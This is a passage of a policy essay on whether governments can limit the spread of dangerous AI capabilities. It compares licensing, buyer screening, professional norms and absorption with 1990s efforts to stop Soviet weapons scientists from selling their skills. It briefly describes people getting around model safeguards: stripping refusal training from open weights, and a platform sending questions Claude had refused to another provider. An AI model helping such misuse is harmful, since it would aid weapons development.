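Governments also need to know what developers are doing. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. The weapons laboratories' experience is encouraging here, because American and Russian scientists were eager to work together and pressed their governments to remove obstacles. American and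 Chinese AI researchers might do the same, though their companies compete for customers and the weapons laboratories did not.

### Professional norms

Most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey felt responsible for how others used their research. They also felt a duty to put Russia's interests above their own, according to the Wilson Center. That sense of duty would restrain a scientist whose government opposed a sale, but not one whose employer had arranged it, as the two Russian missile companies did when they sent staff to Iran.

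A scientist with scruples can also report a buyer. Suppose a buyer approaches scientists one at a time until somebody agrees or somebody reports the approach, and suppose that one refusal in five leads to a report. If *p* is the share of scientists who are willing, the buyer finds a seller first with a probability of

*p* ÷ (*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)),

which is about 63 percent when *p* is 25 percent and 41 percent when *p* is 12 percent. The reporting rate is invented, but without any reports a persistent buyer would always succeed in the end. A closed provider can do something similar, since it can investigate a blocked request and share what it finds with the authorities. An open-weight model running on someone's own computer gives nobody any warning.

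Training a model to refuse substitutes for a scientist's conscience, but users who have the weights can often remove that training. The norms of the people who build models matter more. These people take public positions. For example, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28 (Willison, 2026).

But AI developers disagree about what responsible conduct is. Four days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Their letter, posted on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeals to the tradition of open-source software, in which programmers share code so that others can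 study and improve it. Many AI researchers regard publishing as the responsible thing to do, whereas Soviet warhead designers worked in secret and had no professional reason to publish a design. Professional norms alone will therefore not keep weights private.

### Licensing

Licences worked best on know-how when officials could check a contract, a job or a trip. Buying advanced chips for a data center or sending a closed model's weights abroad leaves the same sort of record. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but concludes that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

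In the 1990s the United States tried to license software that anyone can copy. It restricted exports of encryption programs, which scramble messages so that outsiders cannot read them, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released one. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and his colleague Arvind Narayanan cite this history as a warning against restricting AI in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It is good evidence that such controls are hard to sustain, but weaker evidence that losing them does no harm, because encryption mainly protects people and a model that can plan an attack may not.

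Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process. They wrote before the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, but the order meets all three criteria. A related criticism in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, is that review with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer and may reward companies that get on well with the government. The same analysis adds that rules about releasing models do not address the dangers of models that companies use only internally.

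These objections concern how a government runs licensing, and publishing the standards and allowing appeals would answer several of them. No similar change would make licensing work for model weights that are already public.

### Screening buyers

The programs of the 1990s barely screened buyers. They mostly tried to identify the right sellers, and a scientist who received an offer had to judge the visitor alone, as Yuri Spiridonov did with the Iranian delegation. The provider of a closed AI model can check every customer and compare each one with millions of others, so screening buyers is a much stronger mechanism for closed models than it was for scientists.

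In 1992, governments had a short list of buyers they feared, but a dangerous AI customer could be anyone. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Danilenko's diamond contract also looked innocent. Screening is therefore likely to work best against people with no credible reason to ask, and worst against trained scientists at real institutes, who are also best able to use the answers.

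Strict screening by one provider can also send customers to another. When Claude refused questions from the virologists' platform, the platform sent them to another provider. Providers can reduce this by sharing what they find, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic did so with other AI companies. Sharing cannot affect a model that somebody runs at home.

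Screening sales of physical materials avoids this problem, because it makes no difference where the buyer got the instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the sequence. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening, as do many people who disagree with them about restricting models.

### The difficulty of absorption

Absorption is the only one of these mechanisms that still works after someone has published the weights, because it does not require the seller's cooperation. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives further reasons to expect it to last in biology. Written procedures may need adapting even to the acidity of the local water, and American and Soviet programs, despite their experts, sometimes had contamination problems they could not overcome.

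A government can also make absorption harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports export controls and would add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, because inspections can disrupt a secret program even if inspectors never catch anyone in the act.

But AI may erode this barrier, as it already has in hacking. In physical projects, a model can remain available for advice after something fails. When the Yemeni group's test rocket apparently failed, its members asked Claude why within hours. A buyer who had hired a visiting scientist might have waited months for that advice, or never received it. The case suggests that a model could help a group with some experience learn faster from its failures. It does not show that a model can replace experience, because the group already had relevant expertise and hardware, and there is no evidence that it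 fielded a working weapon.

Absorption is therefore a reason to expect more time, particularly in biology, but how much is uncertain, and a better model could shorten it.

### Should governments try to limit the spread?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made an unusually clear case for nonproliferation in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. As *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) summarizes their proposal, governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would keep models from helping with attacks. These measures were meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other malicious actors. A different part of their paper dealt with competition between great powers.

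Their case rests on the size of the worst outcomes. They argue that waiting to see what happens is reckless if enough people want to carry out a massive attack, current defenses cannot reliably stop them, and one success could kill millions. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts this account of the danger. She also grants that anyone who wants to permanently keep these models from spreading has few options beyond those Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

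Toner thinks that keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading forever is the wrong goal, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. The most advanced model at any time needs an enormous computing cluster, which a government can find. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and within a couple of years that model may run on a powerful home computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become both more intrusive and less effective over time.

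Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. She would support limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, along with better forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also reduce the harm from the AI that does spread.

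The gap between open-weight and closed models has since shrunk, at least in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Across all capabilities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the gap at three to twelve months.

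Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restriction gains a few months at most, so the urgent task is to build resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one technical advance that made training cheaper could break it. They point out that, for years, programs have searched software for flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these programs, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

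That record is encouraging for hacking but is little evidence about biology. Anthropic's Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. Governments also haven't shown that they will use the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many agencies, legislators and companies to act together, which the US government is bad at, whereas the executive branch can restrict a company on its own. Relying on resilience is also brittle, because it depends on governments doing what they have so far neglected.

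The two sides are closer than they sound. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and asks for testing, tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale copying of models. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether a delay would be long enough to matter, which depends on absorption as well as on the gap between models:

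time for defenders = time until an open-weight model catches up + time an attacker then needs to use it.

In hacking, the total delay is little more than the four-to-seven-month gap between models that Britain's institute measured. In biology, attackers also need time to use what a model gives them, which could add years for a group without experienced staff but perhaps much less for a competent team. The same restriction could therefore be more useful in biology than the gap between models suggests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also makes the acceptable level of capability depend on defenses, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once hospitals and power companies are better protected.

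Delay was also more valuable in the Soviet case, because the problem shrank while the grants were delaying it. Russian salaries recovered, scientists retired and unused skills faded. AI models improve and get cheaper during any delay that restrictions create, so the delay has little value unless somebody uses it to build defenses.

The time available depends heavily on what China allows its developers to publish. Xi Jinping, China's leader, said in July 2026 that the country must encourage open source, but in the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.
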